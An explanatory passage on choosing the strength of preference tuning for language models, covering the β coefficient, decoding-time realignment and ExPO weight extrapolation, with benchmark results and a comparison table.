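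The best strength can also depend on what users want from the model. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) tunes a model to edit molecules. Stronger tuning, through a higher learning rate or a lower β, made the edits more likely to improve the desired properties, but the new molecules resembled the originals less. The paper recommends strong tuning for chemists who want the largest improvement and weak tuning for those who need to preserve the molecule's core structure.

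### Changing the strength while the model writes

Developers can also adjust the strength of a finished model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the formula for the optimal model, in which the reward appears only as r/β. Multiplying r/β by a number λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ, and the ratio between the tuned and the starting model already contains r/β. The optimal model for a coefficient of β/λ is therefore

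$$\pi_{\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the starting model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. In the two-answer example, tuning at β = 1 raised the probability of answer A from 50% to 80%. With λ = 0.5 the probability is 67%, and with λ = 2 it is 94%, the same as tuning at β = 0.5 would give.

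Like the optimal model, this is impractical to calculate for whole answers, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. Both models score every possible next token, and the program adds λ times the tuned model's scores to (1 − λ) times the starting model's, then converts the totals into probabilities. The result is approximate, and running two models doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer. Developers can avoid this overhead by using the method only to find a promising β and then retraining at that value.

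To test the approximation, the team tuned a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts with reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. They used it to imitate values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01, retrained the model at each value, and had PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models performed similarly, and both showed that a lower, less cautious β would have been better. When the team tuned with DPO on the same task, also at β = 0.1, the approximation indicated that a higher β would be better.

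The approximation is less reliable for λ above 1, where it extrapolates beyond what the tuned model learned. As λ grew, imitated and retrained models differed more in how often they ranked human-labelled pairs correctly. At λ = 10, the chat model Zephyr began running words together.

Zephyr was already close to its best MT-Bench score at λ = 1, so stronger tuning could raise the score only slightly. When the team retrained it more weakly, at β = 0.2 instead of 0.1, its score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23 out of ten, and it kept more of its maths ability. When the score changes this little near its peak, that is a reason to choose the weaker setting.

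### Extrapolating the weights

A cheaper method changes the model's weights (its learned parameters) directly. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, subtract the starting model's weights from the tuned model's and go further in the same direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

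With α = 0.5, the weights move 50% further in the direction tuning moved them. An α between −1 and 0 moves them back towards the starting model, which usually gives a result between those of the starting and tuned models. The new model takes no more compute to run than the old one, but Liu and colleagues found that mixing weights worked less well than mixing token scores.

The team applied this method, ExPO, to twelve released models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, choosing α for each from five values between 0.1 and 0.5. All twelve improved on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and average scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests rose slightly overall. Zheng, Wang and colleagues conclude that most open models haven't had optimal preference training. If they are right, under-optimisation is common even among popular models.

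Longer answers explain part of the improvement. The average gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.4 percentage points, but only 2.1 after adjusting for length. For one model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustment reduced the gain from 10.1 points to 2.4. Extrapolation exaggerates whatever changes tuning made to the model, including a tendency to write longer answers.

How the team chose α may explain some of the rest. They picked the value that scored best with a reward model, and the original models had no such adjustment. The reward model wasn't used to train any of the twelve models, but it may share preferences with the GPT-4 judge that scored the results.

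Extrapolation may also do something that more training doesn't. The team tuned a model on different shares of UltraFeedback and then extrapolated each version. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 8.7%:

| Share of the data | After DPO | After DPO and ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
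| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The model tuned on 20% of the data and then extrapolated beat the one tuned on all of it. Raising the learning rate or adding epochs on the same 20% also improved the reward model's score, but never as much as extrapolation did. If the model had only needed stronger tuning, more training should have worked about as well. The team suspects that the model learns misleading patterns such as length when it trains for longer, whereas early training moves it in a better direction. If so, the released models had moved in a good direction but not far enough, and training them longer on the same labels might not have helped.

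The results for Zephyr suggest that some released models were probably under-tuned and others weren't. Extrapolation raised the length-adjusted win rate of an earlier version by 3.6 points, but the version that Liu and colleagues tested gained only 0.8 points, which fits their finding that its tuning strength was already about right.
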